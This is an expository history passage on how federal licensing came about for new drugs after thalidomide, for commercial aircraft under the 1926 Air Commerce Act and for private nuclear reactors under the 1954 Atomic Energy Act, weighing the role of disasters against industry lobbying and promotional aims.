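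For months the thalidomide disaster did nothing to advance stronger drug laws. The FDA had known of the German withdrawal since November 1961. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had spent six weeks in Germany examining children harmed by the drug, described them to Kelsey in April 1962 and later to a House committee that was considering stronger drug laws. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press carried a couple of reports, and the press lost interest. Then Kefauver and his staff gave the story of how Kelsey had kept the drug off the market to the *Washington Post*, which ran it on its front page on July 15, 1962.

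Other newspapers picked up the *Post* story at once. At a press conference in August, President Kennedy warned Americans that they might have thalidomide in their medicine cabinets. Kefauver reintroduced his bill with provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent a similar disaster, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). Kelsey remembered that a fight of five or six years "suddenly melted away". Both houses passed the bill unanimously on October 2, and Kennedy signed it on October 10, 87 days after the *Post* story.

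In the United States, thalidomide was closer to a near miss than to a disaster, because it revealed a serious danger but did little of the harm it could have done. It influenced Congress partly because the injured children in Europe showed what Kelsey had prevented, and partly because a senator with a stalled bill saw that the story could revive it. A congressional committee had already had access to the same facts that spring.

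The final Act left out the provisions Kefauver cared about most, including price controls. Its table of contents lists only one section on patents, which concerns information about them. A few remnants of the price campaign stayed in. For example, advertisements for prescription drugs had to print the drug's common name at least half as large as the brand name, which made it easier for doctors to see when a cheaper version existed. On the law's fiftieth anniversary, Greene and Podolsky wrote in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* that many of the issues behind the deleted provisions had never gone away.

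Lehnhard points out that bills with many of the same aims were already before Congress, so a drug law might have passed without thalidomide. But Kefauver's bill was struggling for support even within his own party, whereas the food and drug bill of the 1930s had come close to passing before the elixir deaths. Thalidomide therefore probably did more to get a law passed than the elixir did, though it had less to do with what the law said.

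### What the amendments changed

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* changed the rules for drugs at almost every stage, from the first test on a patient to removal from the market.

| | Under the 1938 Act | After 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA does not act on an application | The drug could go on sale after 60 days | The drug stays off the market |
| Effectiveness | The maker did not have to prove it | The maker must supply "substantial evidence" |
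| Tests on people | Almost no supervision | The FDA can demand animal tests first, and records |
| Harmful effects found after sale | The maker had no duty to report them | The maker must report them |
| Removing a drug from sale | The government had to show that it was unsafe | It is enough that the drug is no longer shown to be safe, or that evidence of its effect is lacking |
| Factories | Limited powers of inspection | An inspection at least every two years |

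Thalidomide best explains the law's rules on testing. The government could now require a company to submit its animal tests before giving a drug to people, and to get each investigator's signed promise to supervise the patients and not pass the drug to anyone else. Congress left those requirements to the government's discretion but made patient consent compulsory. Senator Jacob Javits of New York proposed the consent rule at the last minute, after the FDA's visits to Merrell's doctors had shown that many of the mothers did not know they were taking an experimental drug. Investigators now had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their agreement, but a wide exception let doctors skip this if they thought it was not feasible or was against the patient's interests.

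The case for affirmative approval rested on the fact that a careless reviewer could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing. Kelsey met her deadlines, so the 60-day rule did no harm in this case, but the FDA still counted the deadlines among the defects of the 1938 Act.

The withdrawal rule would have mattered if Merrell had already been selling the drug. Lenz's early evidence was that about half of the affected families he questioned reported using thalidomide. Specialists in birth defects were slow to accept the link, partly because the drug harmed the child at doses that had no effect on the mother. Under the old standard, the government would have had to show that the drug was unsafe while experts still disagreed. Since 1962 it has been able to withdraw a drug when new evidence puts its safety back in doubt.

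Other parts of the law had little or nothing to do with birth defects. Factories had to follow "current good manufacturing practice" and register with the government every year, and inspectors could check the qualifications of a company's technical staff. The FDA also took over regulation of prescription drug advertising, which it had sought in the 1930s but lost to the Federal Trade Commission.

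### Effectiveness and safety

The best-known clause, on effectiveness, defines "substantial evidence" as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label says. Swann explains that in practice this came to mean trials in which the drug is assigned at random and neither doctors nor patients know who has received it.

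The requirement to prove that a drug is effective did not address the harm thalidomide caused. Thalidomide seemed to be an effective sedative, and Merrell could probably have proved that it worked. Controlled trials would not have revealed the danger unless they had included women in early pregnancy and followed their babies.

One could reply that nobody can judge a drug's safety without knowing what it is good for. FDA Commissioner George Larrick told Congress in 1964 that his agency had for years weighed the effectiveness of drugs for grave diseases, since many would otherwise have been too dangerous to allow. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that if thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, on condition that patients had pregnancy tests and used two forms of contraception. The drug was as dangerous to a fetus as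 in 1960, but it now had a use that justified the risk.

This is a good argument for asking about benefits when a drug is dangerous, but a weaker one for the 1962 law's requirement that makers of harmless drugs also prove that their drugs work. The simpler explanation for that requirement is that Kefauver's hearings had raised the worry about useless drugs, and by October 1962 no member of Congress wanted to vote against the bill that addressed this worry.

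The hearings had identified a real problem, however. The law authorized a review of the drugs that had gone on sale since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and in 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to examine them. By 1984, with the work nearly complete, the agency had concluded that about a third of these drugs were ineffective.

### Britain and West Germany

In Britain, where doctors had prescribed thalidomide, makers had to register new drugs with the Ministry of Health, but the main check on safety came after a drug was on sale. In 1963 the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs to review new products before sale, much as the United States had done since 1938. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, reports that Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971, when the Medicines Act of 1968 took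 effect.

West Germany, where thalidomide was first sold, took even longer. It did not require approval based on proof of both safety and effectiveness until a 1976 law took effect in 1978.

The amount of harm does not easily explain this order, or how strict each country's law was. The United States had very few victims, yet it legislated first and passed the strictest law. It had an agency with two decades of experience in reviewing drugs, which could say exactly which powers it lacked, and a bill that its sponsor could amend within weeks. Britain fits the common account better, since a disaster at home led to a safety review before sale in about two years, but its stricter law took most of a decade.

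### What the law cost

Companies introduced fewer new drugs after the 1962 law, a drawback that Sam Peltzman was the first economist to quantify, in his 1973 study *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs that contain a compound nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

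To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman built a model in which companies introduce new drugs in delayed response to demand for medicine, using measures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared afterwards under the old rules. The prediction was far above the actual number, and he attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

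He then asked what patients had gained in return. If companies had been fooling doctors with useless drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen over its first few years as doctors found out. Comparing the demand for drugs soon after launch with demand four years later, he saw little difference, and inferred that the waste had been small. Seidman summarizes the resulting balance:

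- a gain of roughly $100 million a year from lower spending on ineffective drugs
- a loss of $300 million to $400 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information about them
- a loss of about $50 million a year from weaker competition

Peltzman was more tentative about safety, but he thought the country would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major advances sooner. He wanted Congress to repeal the amendments.

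At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA witnesses replied that the decline had begun before 1962, as Peltzman knew, and that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the FDA's choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant fall. An FDA witness also objected that the agency had no way to put a price on a human life or on the injuries that thalidomide caused. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to patients who die waiting for a drug. The chairman, Senator Gaylord Nelson, demanded that Peltzman name one important drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs sold in Britain, but said that he was not a pharmacologist and that his case depended just as much on drugs nobody had developed.

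The pharmacologist William Wardell identified specific drugs that Americans lacked by comparing those that reached American and British patients between 1962 and 1971. He found the United States well behind. British doctors thought the missing drugs important, while most American doctors had not heard of them. Wardell concluded that American caution had done more harm than good, but he did not want to abolish licensing. He favored approving more drugs sooner and monitoring them more closely once they were in use. The FDA took him more seriously than it had taken Peltzman. It had approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, and staff members blamed one reviewer who believed there were already enough drugs on the market. In 1974 the head of its drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials that the United States lagged behind.

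Peltzman's estimate of waste is also hard to reconcile with the government's review of the older drugs. He cited expert ratings that classed fewer than one in ten new chemical entities as ineffective, while the review found about a third of new drugs ineffective. The two do not cover the same products, because the review included many new combinations and versions of existing drugs as well as new compounds. Still, a study that judges a drug's usefulness by whether doctors keep prescribing it will miss useless drugs that doctors continue to like.

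The most damaging criticism of Peltzman's model came from Grabowski and his colleagues, who shared his suspicion that the law had slowed innovation but objected that he had left out everything except demand. Companies may have run short of easy discoveries after the rush of the 1950s, and better science made testing more expensive regardless of the law. Thalidomide must also have frightened firms and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that the number of adventurous new drugs would have dropped even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

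To separate these causes, Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where the scientific difficulties and the fear were much the same but the law was milder until 1971. New drugs became scarcer in Britain as well, which suggests that Peltzman attributed too much of the American decline to the amendments. But British companies' output of new drugs per pound spent on research showed no clear break when the safety committee began work in 1963, whereas the American figures showed a sharp one in 1962. The comparison is imperfect, because many of Britain's drugs came from American companies that were subject to the new law. The amendments probably account for a substantial part of the American decline, but certainly not all of it. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later working paper, applies Peltzman's method to the fast approval of vaccines in 2020 and finds unprecedented net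 benefits.

Congress investigated the FDA for approving drugs much more often than for failing to approve them. In the 1970s FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that there had been so many hearings criticizing the approval of a new drug that his agency had not tried to count them. He said it could not find one hearing in its entire history that had investigated a failure to approve.

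## Did air crashes bring about the licensing of aircraft in 1926?

Air crashes played only a small, mostly indirect part in the passage of the Air Commerce Act of 1926, although they killed many Americans in the early 1920s. The Act required federal licenses for commercial aircraft and their pilots. Aircraft makers and airlines had been asking for such a law since 1921. The crash that did most to hurry Congress destroyed a Navy airship, and the Act did not apply to the Navy.

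### Surplus planes and flying circuses

After the First World War the government sold thousands of military aircraft cheaply, mostly JN-4 "Jenny" trainers. Many buyers were pilots who had just left the Army. In *Taking Off*, a history of aviation policy between the wars, Johnson (2011) describes how these "barnstormers" flew from town to town, selling rides and performing stunts. They navigated by road maps or railroad tracks.

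No federal agency examined the pilots or inspected their planes. The government had briefly licensed civilian flyers during the war, but only as a security measure. That program ended in July 1919, according to the FAA's historical chronology.

TIME's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies* reports accident figures for 1922 collected by the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, a trade association. About 1,200 civilian planes flew that year. Established companies operated half of them and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. The "gypsy" pilots had 122 accidents, which injured 100. The chamber was lobbying for a federal law, so these figures helped its case. They are also not adjusted for how much each group flew, and a day of joyrides involves far more takeoffs and landings than a day on a mail route. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of a tenfold difference.

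The next year was worse. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 179 barnstorming accidents in 1923, which killed 85 people and injured 126. Flying the mail was dangerous too. Johnson writes that only eight of the first forty pilots the Post Office hired for its airmail service were alive eight years later.

Barnstorming killed about as many people in that one year as Elixir Sulfanilamide did in 1937. Many towns banned flying circuses, but Congress considered several bills and passed none. The deaths came a few at a time, all over the country, and the danger was part of what drew the crowds. No single company was to blame, whereas Massengill was to blame for the elixir.

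### Why the industry wanted rules

In 1921 more than fifty executives from airlines, aircraft makers and engine makers petitioned President Warren Harding for federal leadership. Harding had asked Congress that April to create an aviation bureau in the Department of Commerce. Herbert Hoover, his Commerce Secretary, met industry groups in July. In his notes for the meeting, Hoover called for an inspection service and "some pilot license system", so that stunt flying by incompetent operators would not bring civil aviation "into bad repute".

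The companies had several reasons for wanting a law, the most obvious being public fear. Most Americans thought of flying as a dangerous entertainment, and those who flew could not tell a sound plane from a bad one. TIME complained that the public seemed to accept "every machine as airworthy". Careful companies therefore got little credit, and lost customers whenever somebody else's plane crashed. Manufacturers hoped that federal certificates would drive out unsafe designs and persuade the public to trust the rest.

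Airlines also had no liability insurance, according to *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, an essay by Downs, an archivist at the National Archives. Insurers presumably found it hard to price coverage for uninspected planes and untested pilots.

Pilots needed airways, which were marked and lighted routes, to fly at night or in bad weather. Hoover argued that no company would build beacons and emergency landing fields, because its competitors could use them for free. He pointed out that the government had provided ships with lighthouses and buoys for 125 years. The industry also feared having to satisfy different rules in every state. For these companies, licensing was part of a bargain that included a good deal of federal help.

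Hoover told a congressman in 1921 that aviation was "the only industry that favors having itself regulated". Historians often repeat the remark, but *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926* (Lee 1984) calls it hyperbole, which Hoover probably wrote to enliven a speech the congressman was preparing. Other industries had wanted regulation before, and some AI companies have since asked for it.

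People in aviation disagreed about regulation. Downs describes the lobby as disunited and its members as suspicious of one another. The trade journal Aviation warned manufacturers and operators about the effects of strict regulation in an earlier editorial, mentioned in Aviation Week (1925). Itinerant pilots had the most to lose, but they had little money and no obvious spokesman. This may be why the politics were so different from those of the drug bill in the 1930s. Drug companies fought rules that would apply to all of them, whereas the established aviation companies asked for rules that their cheapest competitors would find hardest to meet.

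Congress was slow to respond. Some earlier aviation bills passed the Senate and then died in the House. Johnson, following the aviation historian Nick Komons, blames a lack of public pressure, since the demand for legislation came from one small industry. The Contract Air Mail Act of February 1925, known as the Kelly Act, transferred the Post Office's airmail routes to private companies, so pilots without any license would now be carrying the United States mail for profit. Downs thinks some kind of federal regulation was inevitable after the Kelly Act.

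### The *Shenandoah* and the Morrow Board

In early September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 of its crew. A Navy seaplane had just gone missing on a flight to Hawaii. General Billy Mitchell, an Army flyer who wanted an independent air force, accused the administration of criminal neglect, and President Calvin Coolidge had him court-martialed. On September 12 Coolidge appointed a nine-member board, led by the banker Dwight Morrow, to study how best to use aircraft "in national defense".

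The crash had therefore raised a question about military aviation. Mitchell's allies in Congress wanted a single department for all flying, civil and military, and a House committee under Florian Lampert seemed likely to support them. Coolidge was worried about that committee well before the airship was lost. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* dates his concern to the end of the committee's hearings in early 1925, and says he set up the Morrow Board to regain control of the debate. According to Downs, Coolidge told Morrow in March that he might want him to look into airplanes.

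The Morrow Board heard 99 witnesses. It rejected the idea of a single department and recommended a Bureau of Air Navigation in the Department of Commerce to look after civil flying. The Lampert committee disagreed with the board about the armed forces, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Report Lampert Aircraft Committee* (1926) shows that it wanted the same bureau, to regulate and encourage commercial flying. The dispute that the *Shenandoah* had inflamed had little to do with commercial flying.

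Coolidge had held much the same view since at least December 1923, when he told Congress that "laws should be passed regulating aviation" (Coolidge Review, *When Aviation Took Off*). When he endorsed the new bureau two years later in his *Special Message to Congress* (Coolidge 1925), he gave the development of commercial aviation as the reason.

Senator Hiram Bingham, who had served on the Morrow Board, introduced a bill that resembled the earlier failed bills, and the Senate passed it in December 1925. In the House, Representative James Parker replaced it with a fuller version. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer, wrote much of the wording. According to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*, he was also general counsel of National Air Transport, an airmail contractor he had helped to organize. The House version gave the government power to issue and suspend certificates for pilots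 and aircraft. It also covered flights within a single state, which the Senate bill did not. The final bill kept the certificates but limited them to interstate and foreign flying. Coolidge signed it on May 20, 1926.

The *Shenandoah* crashed before the Act passed, but the Act's certificates were for civil aircraft and would not have kept a Navy airship out of a storm. Barnstorming crashes are a more plausible cause of licensing because they involved the kind of planes the Act covered.

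The evidence that any crash put the licensing clause into the law is weak. Hoover wanted inspection and pilot licenses in July 1921, before the worst years of barnstorming and four years before the *Shenandoah* was lost. The certificates do appear in the House bill after the airship's loss, but an airline's lawyer wrote much of that bill, and the clause has nothing to do with airships. By contrast, the 1938 clause on new drugs dealt with the exact failure that had killed the elixir's victims.

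Crashes did matter, but less directly than in the common account, in which deaths anger the public and the public pushes Congress to act. In 1925 Hoover cited the country's accidents as proof of the "need of government inspection". Barnstorming deaths also frightened away customers, which led companies to ask for licensing.

Congress would probably have passed a similar law without the *Shenandoah*, because unregulated companies were about to start flying the mail and both the president and the rival committee wanted a bureau in the Department of Commerce. But the airship's loss led to Mitchell's outburst and made the matter urgent for Coolidge, who generally preferred to let issues fade away. He summoned congressional leaders and told them to carry out the Morrow report. The House had let earlier bills die, so without this pressure the law might have taken another year or two.

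### How the Act licensed aircraft

The U.S. Congress's *Air Commerce Act of 1926* in effect required a license to fly an aircraft for business across a state line. Section 3 told the Secretary of Commerce to register an aircraft if its owner asked. Section 11 made it unlawful to fly an unregistered aircraft in interstate or foreign air commerce, or to fly a registered one without an aircraft certificate. The crew of a registered aircraft, including its mechanics, also needed certificates.

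Before registering a new aircraft, the Secretary could demand full details of its design, the calculations behind it, and the materials and methods used to build it. He rated the plane's airworthiness on that basis. He could also order examinations of planes in service and change their ratings. To save money and staff, he could accept reports from qualified people who worked for the manufacturer or the owner.

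This was affirmative approval, because a plane could not fly merely because its application had gone unanswered for a set time. The drug law of 1938 would later allow medicines to be sold on that basis. The Secretary also had halting power, since he could suspend or revoke a certificate before holding a hearing. The owner had 20 days to ask for a public hearing, and the Secretary had to hold it within 20 days of the request and decide within ten days after it ended. If he missed these deadlines, the suspension was invalid. Flying without a certificate carried a civil penalty of $500, which the government could collect by seizing the plane if the owner or the pilot in command was at fault.

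The Act did not require certificates for many aircraft. Government aircraft needed one only if their operators chose to register them. Planes flown for pleasure, even between states, did not need one, nor did planes that did business entirely within one state. A barnstormer who stayed in Ohio could work without a license, but one who flew into Indiana to sell rides could not, because the Act's definition of air commerce included flying a plane to the place where its owner would do business with it. Air traffic rules, such as minimum heights, applied to everyone. Congress had left flights within a state to the states on the advice of a committee of government aeronautics experts. Downs faults these experts for ignoring the danger of licensed and unlicensed planes sharing the same sky.

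Some of the Act followed international practice. It declared that the United States had complete sovereignty over its airspace. *A Summary of the Law in Relation to Aerial Navigation* outlines the Paris Convention of 1919, an international agreement on flying that opens with the same principle. The letter "N" that still begins the registration numbers of American planes also came from a 1919 convention.

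The Act's section on promotion, which comes before its section on regulation, required the Secretary "to foster air commerce" by encouraging airports and airways, studying how the industry could grow and supporting research. The same section required him to "investigate, record, and make public" the causes of civil air accidents, although his own department would run the beacons and approve the planes. The Atomic Energy Commission later had a similar conflict between promoting and regulating reactors. Few people objected in 1926, perhaps because the industry wanted regulation mainly as a form of promotion.

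### The first type certificate

MacCracken became the first head of the new Aeronautics Branch in August 1926. According to the FAA's short history, his rules came out of many conferences with pilots, operators, manufacturers, the armed forces and the Post Office. They took effect on December 31. Parks (2011), in *The first regulations*, describes a 45-page document with seven pages on airworthiness.

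A new plane had to fly for half an hour with a full load to show it was stable. It also had to make five figure eights in a row around two markers 1,500 feet apart, at 1,000 feet, without rising or falling more than 200 feet. A private pilot needed ten hours of solo flying and had to pass a test of turns and landings. Owners had to have each plane checked every 24 hours and inspected more thoroughly after every 100 hours of use.

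Existing operators who applied by May 1, 1927, could keep flying as before until July 1 while the Branch considered their applications. So for a few months, unapproved planes and pilots could still legally carry paying passengers.

The Branch made its first official airworthiness inspection on December 7, 1926, of a Stinson Detroiter on its way to a Canadian buyer. According to the FAA's chronology, it issued its first type certificate on March 29, 1927, for the Buhl Airster C-A3, a three-seat open biplane. A type certificate approves a design, so the government doesn't have to review the drawings again for each plane built to it. The 1926 Act doesn't mention type certificates, but it let the Secretary issue "such other certificates" as he thought necessary. The Branch used this phrase to create the type certificate, which is still the main federal license for a new aircraft design.

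The Branch had issued nine type certificates by the end of June 1927, 47 a year later and 287 by January 1930. A historian cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine holds that the new safety rules ended barnstorming by the late 1920s, so the established companies had largely got what they wanted. Relations between the regulator and the industry were warm. In 1928 the National Aeronautic Association gave the Branch the Collier Trophy, an award for achievement in aviation. MacCracken had sat on the association's board until he took office.

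### What later crashes changed

On March 31, 1931, a Fokker airliner with a wooden wing broke up over Kansas, killing all eight people aboard, including Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach and one of the most famous men in the country. Moisture had weakened the glue inside the wing, where an inspector could not easily see it.

Congress did not pass a new licensing law in response to the Rockne crash. The Aeronautics Branch used the licensing powers it had held since 1926 to temporarily bar many planes of the same type from carrying passengers, and it made their owners carry out special inspections before the planes could return to service. The crash also pushed the Branch to publish its findings on individual accidents, which it had been reluctant to do even though the Act required it to make the causes public. The Branch had approved the Fokker before the crash, which shows that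 a certificate does not guarantee safety.

The crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico on May 6, 1935, had more influence on legislation. His plane, a Transcontinental & Western Air DC-2, was low on fuel and flying in fog when it hit the ground in Missouri. The Bureau of Air Commerce, as the Branch was now called, blamed the airline, the crew and the weather forecasters. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland, who was also sponsoring the food and drug bill, blamed the bureau for poor navigation aids. Either side may have been partly right, but the bureau was investigating an accident that its own beacons might have helped to cause. Downs traces the later creation of an independent investigating body to this conflict of interest.

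The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created that body, the Air Safety Board, within a new Civil Aeronautics Authority outside the Department of Commerce. Cutting's death made the case for reform much more vivid to his colleagues, but it was only one cause of the Act, and probably not the main one. In February 1934 the government had cancelled all private airmail contracts over charges of favoritism and put Army pilots on the routes, 12 of whom died by Johnson's count. The Air Mail Act that followed split authority over airlines among three agencies, and EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic* reports that the airlines themselves asked the government for something better. TIME's *Transport*, written as the new Authority was being set up, also treated it as the outcome of the 1934 trouble.

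The Branch had first used the vague wording of the earlier law to license aircraft twelve years before the 1938 Act. The Act wrote the type certificate into the statute and gave a new agency the power to issue it. The most important new license was for the airlines' business, and it had little to do with the crash in the Missouri fog. A company now needed federal permission to serve a route, and the Authority could refuse if it thought the service unnecessary. Established airlines welcomed this license because it protected them from new competitors.

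The third crash took place on June 30, 1956, when a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon. All 128 people aboard the two planes died, more than in any earlier American airline accident. Controllers did not keep planes apart in that airspace, so each crew had to see the other plane in time to avoid it.

Of the three crashes, this one has the clearest link to a law, though Congress took two years to act and more collisions happened in the meantime. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission credits the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 to a series of midair collisions and to the approach of jet airliners, whose speed would give pilots even less time to see each other. The Act replaced the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which had taken over the day-to-day work of certification in 1940, with an independent Federal Aviation Agency, the forerunner of today's FAA. The new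 agency also took over safety rulemaking from a separate board and became solely responsible for a common air traffic control system for civil and military planes.

The two airliners that collided over the Grand Canyon had federal certificates, and so did their crews. Stricter tests of the planes or pilots would not have prevented the collision, so Congress had little reason to change who needed a license. It did have good reason to put one agency in charge of the airspace. The new agency took over the system of type certificates, the first of which the Aeronautics Branch had issued to a three-seat biplane.

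## Why were nuclear reactors licensed before any commercial one had run?

Congress required licenses for private reactors in 1954 because it was ending a government monopoly on atomic energy and wanted to let companies in without giving up control. No reactor accident prompted the law, and no company had yet built a power reactor. Unlike the drug and aircraft laws, which restricted existing businesses, the reactor law opened a business that Congress had closed to private companies eight years earlier.

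### The monopoly of 1946

The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, left the U.S. government with ownership of the plants, materials and patents. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred them to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The act also gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release a great deal of energy through a chain reaction. Nobody else could own a plant that made such material, except for research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

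The Act also kept the technology secret. Its category of "restricted data" covered the use of fissionable material for power as well as weapons, so an electric company could not easily learn how to build a reactor. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

Section 7 of the Act already required a premarket license, prohibiting anyone from using atomic energy, or making equipment that used it, without the commission's permission. Before the commission could license a commercial use, it had to report that the use had become practical, and Congress then had 90 days in session to forbid it. Even then, a license could not cover an activity that produced fissionable material, apart from some research and work in the commission's own plants. An ordinary uranium-fueled reactor makes some plutonium whenever it runs, so a company could not have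 obtained a license for a power station. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, written for the NRC, call the result "a virtual Government monopoly".

### Why Congress let companies in

Soon after the war, *Newsweek* listed possible uses of atomic energy, including small power plants for individual homes and tiny generators wired into clothing to keep the wearer cool in summer. By the early 1950s, forecasters were more sober. They expected atomic power to eventually become an important part of the country's energy supply, but did not suggest that anyone needed to build reactors soon.

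Government leaders were in a hurry because they feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop civilian reactors first. Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, described a "nuclear power race" in 1953 and warned that countries short of energy would drift toward the Soviet Union if it won the race. Officials also wanted to show that atomic energy had uses besides bombs. After the Soviet Union set off its first hydrogen device, President Eisenhower told the United Nations in December 1953 that this destructive force could become "a great boon". His Atoms for Peace program took its name from the speech.

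Companies also wanted the law changed. At hearings in 1953 they told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission, that they could make no progress without the secret data. Equipment makers hoped to sell reactors abroad as well as at home. Unlike the established aviation companies of the 1920s, which had wanted licensing itself, the reactor companies wanted the technology, which came with a license requirement.

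Few companies expected quick profits. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1954 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", but Walker and Wellock call this a flight of fancy that neither the commission nor the industry shared. Both expected a reactor to cost far more than a coal plant. The commission was pleasantly surprised that five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for reactors by August 1955.

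Walker and Wellock attribute the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 mostly to the wish to keep the American lead in nuclear technology, raise the country's prestige and show that atomic energy had peaceful uses, and partly to a long-range need for energy. Francis McCune, a General Electric manager, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1954 that an accident was possible however careful the industry might be. But the government's experimental reactors had a good safety record, and officials thought a disaster unlikely.

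### How the 1954 Act licensed reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (*Public Law 703*) kept the general ban but widened the exceptions. Section 101 required a license from the commission to make, acquire, possess, transfer, import or export a reactor. By 2015, the list in the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* also included "use". The 1954 act let companies own reactors but not the fuel, which still belonged to the government.

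Much of the license came from the 1946 Act.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could own a power station's reactor | In practice, only the government | An American company with a license |
| What had to happen before the commission issued commercial licenses | A finding of "practical value", a report to Congress and a 90-day wait | A written finding of "practical value" |
| What a commercial applicant had to show or promise | A useful purpose for the material, the means to meet safety standards, and a willingness to share technical data | The same, plus a promise to obey the safety standards |
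| How long a license lasted | A period that the commission chose | The same, up to 40 years |

The Act created separate classes of license for commercial reactors and for research. The commission could not issue a commercial license for a type of reactor until it had found that type to be of practical value. Until then, a company's power station counted as a research and development project, meant to find out whether such a plant could be practical. By 1961, nine developmental power reactors had received provisional construction permits, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision that year in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*.

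For research reactors and reactors used in medical treatment, the Act required the commission to impose only "the minimum amount" of regulation that would let it protect national security and public health and safety. The commission still had a duty to the public, but this instruction encouraged leniency in doubtful cases. Most cases in the 1950s were doubtful, because engineers did not know for certain how radiation would affect the materials inside a reactor or how long steel would last under stress there. Willard Libby, another commissioner, worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would end the technology before it could develop.

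A company had to get two permissions in turn:

1. *A construction permit.* The company described the site, the design, the safety features and how it planned to run the plant. The commission's staff reviewed the application, and so did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The commissioners then decided. If some technical information was still missing, they could issue a provisional permit as long as they had "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of that general type could run at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public".
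2. *An operating license.* When the plant was finished, the company brought its application up to date. The commission had to find that the reactor as built would provide "adequate protection" to the public before the company could load fuel and start it.

Both permissions were affirmative approvals, which the drug law of the time did not yet require.

The commission could split the decision this way because nobody expected a reactor design to be complete at the start. The two steps let a company begin building while still working out how to make the plant safe, which suited a government that wanted reactors soon.

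The commission did not have to hold a public hearing before issuing a construction permit. People who objected could ask to intervene afterward. Once a license was in force, the commission could demand further sworn statements at any time to decide whether to change or revoke it. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the commission could suspend any license, take back the fuel or order the plant to run. Reactor operators needed their own licenses, as pilots and mechanics did under the 1926 air law.

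### The Fermi 1 permit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a reactor, later known as Fermi 1, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. The company's 21 members were 14 utilities and seven equipment manufacturers, according to an appeals court opinion published by Justia.

The applicants wanted to build a fast breeder reactor. Fast neutrons from its core would turn a surrounding blanket of ordinary uranium into plutonium, so the reactor would make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it used. Engineers had much less experience with this design than with the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications.

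The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the commission that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". It also doubted that the company could settle the open questions before the planned startup, and urged the commission to do more experiments on breeder reactors.

The commission did not publish the report or send it to the Joint Committee. It became known in June 1956, at hearings on the commission's budget. Representative Clarence Cannon, who thought private companies were doing too little, suggested to Strauss that this company did not intend to build anything. Strauss replied that it would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend the ceremony, although the commission was still deciding whether to allow construction. The next day Murray, who was trying to show that the commission needed more money for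 research, revealed the advisers' doubts.

The Joint Committee asked for the report. The commission offered a copy only if the committee would keep it confidential, and the committee refused. The governor of Michigan asked as well, and the commission told him it would be "inappropriate" to release an internal document.

The commission's staff was more hopeful, because the company had agreed to run tests that would answer the advisers' questions. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one for the permit, with Murray against, and added the word "conditional" to it. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, conceded they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said waiting "might delay a very important program". The permit was dated August 4, four days before the ceremony.

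The commission's duty to promote reactors evidently influenced its judgment of this one. Walker and Wellock do not think the commission neglected safety, but they explain that officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors. Officials were also under pressure from the Joint Committee, which criticized the secrecy but complained that the program was too slow.

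Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, had his staff study whether separate agencies should promote and regulate reactors. The staff advised against a split for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson proposed smaller reforms instead. Congress passed them in 1957, making licensing stricter in response to a withheld report, without waiting for an accident. The reforms gave the advisory committee a statutory basis, made its reports on license applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

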